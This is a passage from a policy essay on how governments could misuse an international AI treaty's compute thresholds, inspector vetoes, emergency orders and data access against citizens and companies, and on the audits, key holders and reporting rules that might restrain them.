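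The rule would also have to cover definitions. Under the MIRI agreement, a cluster also needs registration if its chips have more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total, or if it passes the limit only because its owner links separate machines to work together. Officials could leave the headline limit alone and change the memory limit, or count all the computers on a home network as one cluster. If the auditor published how many private individuals were on the register, a jump from 200 to 200,000 would be hard to hide, even if the change that caused it was made in a technical annex.

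This safeguard fails if legislators are frightened enough to agree. They might be right to agree, because a home computer that could train a dangerous model would be a real problem. Citizens would lose some freedom, but by an open vote and with a chance to reverse it at the next renewal. The vote could also conflict with the treaty. The MIRI agreement lets the two leading governments lower thresholds without asking any parliament, so a country whose parliament refused a lower threshold would be in breach.

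### A leader wants a rival's data centre shut down

Suppose a president wants to ruin the owner of an AI company for giving money to the opposition. A remote shutdown control would do it, but the MIRI agreement contains a less visible method. American and Chinese inspectors must both approve any training run above 10²² FLOP, and the draft does not require them to give a reason for refusing. An American inspector could stop the company from training new models by never signing the approval, while its machines visibly kept running.

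Notice and remedy would offer the best protection, since the owner would know about the refusal and could afford lawyers. The law would have to require inspectors to give written reasons within a fixed time and let a judge overrule them. Approval statistics would help his case. If inspectors had approved 95 of 100 runs by other companies and none of his ten, the government would have to explain the difference.

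A court can still be too slow. The owner might win after six months, but by then his customers could have moved to a competitor. The draft treaty that accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* partly addresses this with a rule that silence for thirty days normally counts as approval.

Collusion with the other government would be much harder to stop. The president could ask Beijing, as a favour, to have the Chinese inspector refuse. No American judge could question that inspector, and the president would appear blameless. The MIRI agreement also lists remote deactivation among the methods it might use, and would let the Executive Council disable chips if inspectors could not verify their compliance. Disabling them would require both governments' consent, but two leaders who each had a troublesome company at home could agree to each other's requests. An auditor with access to the inspectors'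 measurements could at least report that the chips had passed their tests.

The president would have other weapons too, such as a tax investigation or a cancelled government contract. Treaty safeguards can stop him only from using the treaty's own enforcement system.

### Emergency powers renewed in secret

Under the MIRI agreement, the Director-General can make emergency changes to key thresholds that last up to thirty days without the Executive Council's approval. The agreement doesn't forbid the Director-General from reissuing the same change when it expires, so thirteen consecutive orders could cover a year. The agreement also doesn't require anyone to announce the change, so if the two governments on the council approved the first order, they could keep it in force without telling their legislatures.

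The draft is stricter about bombing. A state that attacks an AI facility must publish a statement that explains the attack's purpose, identifies the target, sets the conditions for stopping and promises to stop once they are met. Drafters could require the same four points for every emergency order. Some details might have to stay secret, but the order's existence and end date would not.

An expiry rule would allow only one renewal without a legislative vote. The rule depends on someone outside the government knowing when the order expires. Key holders could enforce it by refusing to act on an emergency order after thirty days unless they had seen a public vote. The key holder abroad would be especially useful, because a secret government order could silence a domestic court or auditor but would have no force in another country.

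The rule might still fail if government lawyers decided, in a classified opinion, that a slightly different threshold counted as a new emergency and started a new thirty days. A legislature might also renew the power in a long budget bill that few members had read. Protected reporting would be the last defence against the secret opinion, provided the law let employees take the opinion to the auditor or to legislators without first asking the officials who wrote it.

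### Whether governments would drop the safeguards

This assumes that governments would keep the rules. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* calls Plan A's zero data retention "a completely detachable part of the plan" and expects governments to drop it. The same could happen to most of the nine rules. Governments need chip counts and inspections to trust each other, but an American government could stop telling citizens about searches, or dismiss the auditor, without making China any less secure.

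Negotiators could write the safeguards into the treaty, so that dropping them would be a breach that the other party and outside auditors could detect. Some safeguards would be fairly easy to check. Without reading any conversations, an inspector could compare the software on a monitoring device with the published version, confirm that the log's fingerprints still matched, and ask each key holder to prove that it had its piece of the key. Amodo's current projects include memory wipes, which could give evidence that a server had kept no conversations. South writes that such techniques could let people establish whether a provider was keeping data confidential, rather than trust it blindly.

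Auditors can confirm that the official system works as described, but they can't prove that no second tap or copied archive exists. To rule those out, they would have to search the intelligence agencies as well as the data centre, which no great power is likely to allow.

Incentives are a bigger problem than detection. If Chinese inspectors found the American government reading its citizens' chats, China would gain little by risking the treaty over it, and might prefer that nobody examine its own practices. Binding safeguards would therefore do more to help journalists and courts, who could point to a broken legal promise, than to deter either government.

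The prospects are better where governments want the protection for themselves. A commenter on the critic's essay imagines small European states using a European AI company to process state secrets. None would want the others to read its files, so they would set up an audit they all trusted, and private customers could use the same service. The critic doubts that such a service would be open to foreigners, and has more faith in start-ups than in the regulators of the EU, China or the United States. The commenter replies that companies with about equally good models would have to compete on something else, and that privacy is an obvious choice.

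The European idea is stronger than a promise between Washington and Beijing, because a country that cheated would injure its own partners. If opening a French user's conversation required a piece of the key from Germany, that requirement would also protect her from the French government. But this would work only if the same system protected both citizens' conversations and state secrets. Governments could easily buy the secure version for themselves and leave the public with a less secure one.

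When a legislature sets these rules may matter as much as how it drafts them. Scott Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten that institutions with some power at one stage of AI development can try to codify rules that let them keep it at the next. A legislature has the most influence before anybody installs the equipment. It could forbid switching on the taps until the auditor had staff, the key holders had their pieces and a court was ready to hear complaints. A later government could repeal those conditions, but only in public. Another commenter on *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* thinks that only voters who understood the issue and judged politicians by it could force governments to keep such protections, and is "really, really pessimistic" that American voters would.

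### The audits promised in 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and his company committed to embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a developer. OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to match this, according to the news agency ANI. Illinois has an AI audit law, so the duty there doesn't depend on a company's goodwill.

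On 29 September, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a White House accord. It calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

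| Arrangement | Whom it checks | What makes them comply | Could it examine a government's use of treaty records? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Anthropic, and OpenAI if it keeps its pledge | The company's own promise | No |
| White House accord | The six companies that signed | The companies' own promise | No |
| Illinois' audit law | AI companies | State law | No |

These arrangements could make companies more honest about their models, but the journalist would not learn from them that an official had opened her conversations. A stronger state law could not solve this problem either, because American states have no power to supervise federal or Chinese agencies.

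An intelligence official could end up overseeing the accord. Trump said he would name somebody to supervise it, and on 4 October he put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo. If that force supervises the accord, the official who receives complaints about the companies' audits will also lead the agencies with the most to gain from the companies' records.

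Embedded evaluators could also monitor the government. A treaty could place auditors in the national agency that handles the treaty's records, working beside the analysts and seeing the same screens, much like the auditors the MIRI agreement plans for former AI laboratories. Evaluators inside companies might help sooner, because they could notice an unusual government demand for users' conversations. Their contracts would have to let them report it, and a secrecy order could still forbid them from doing so.
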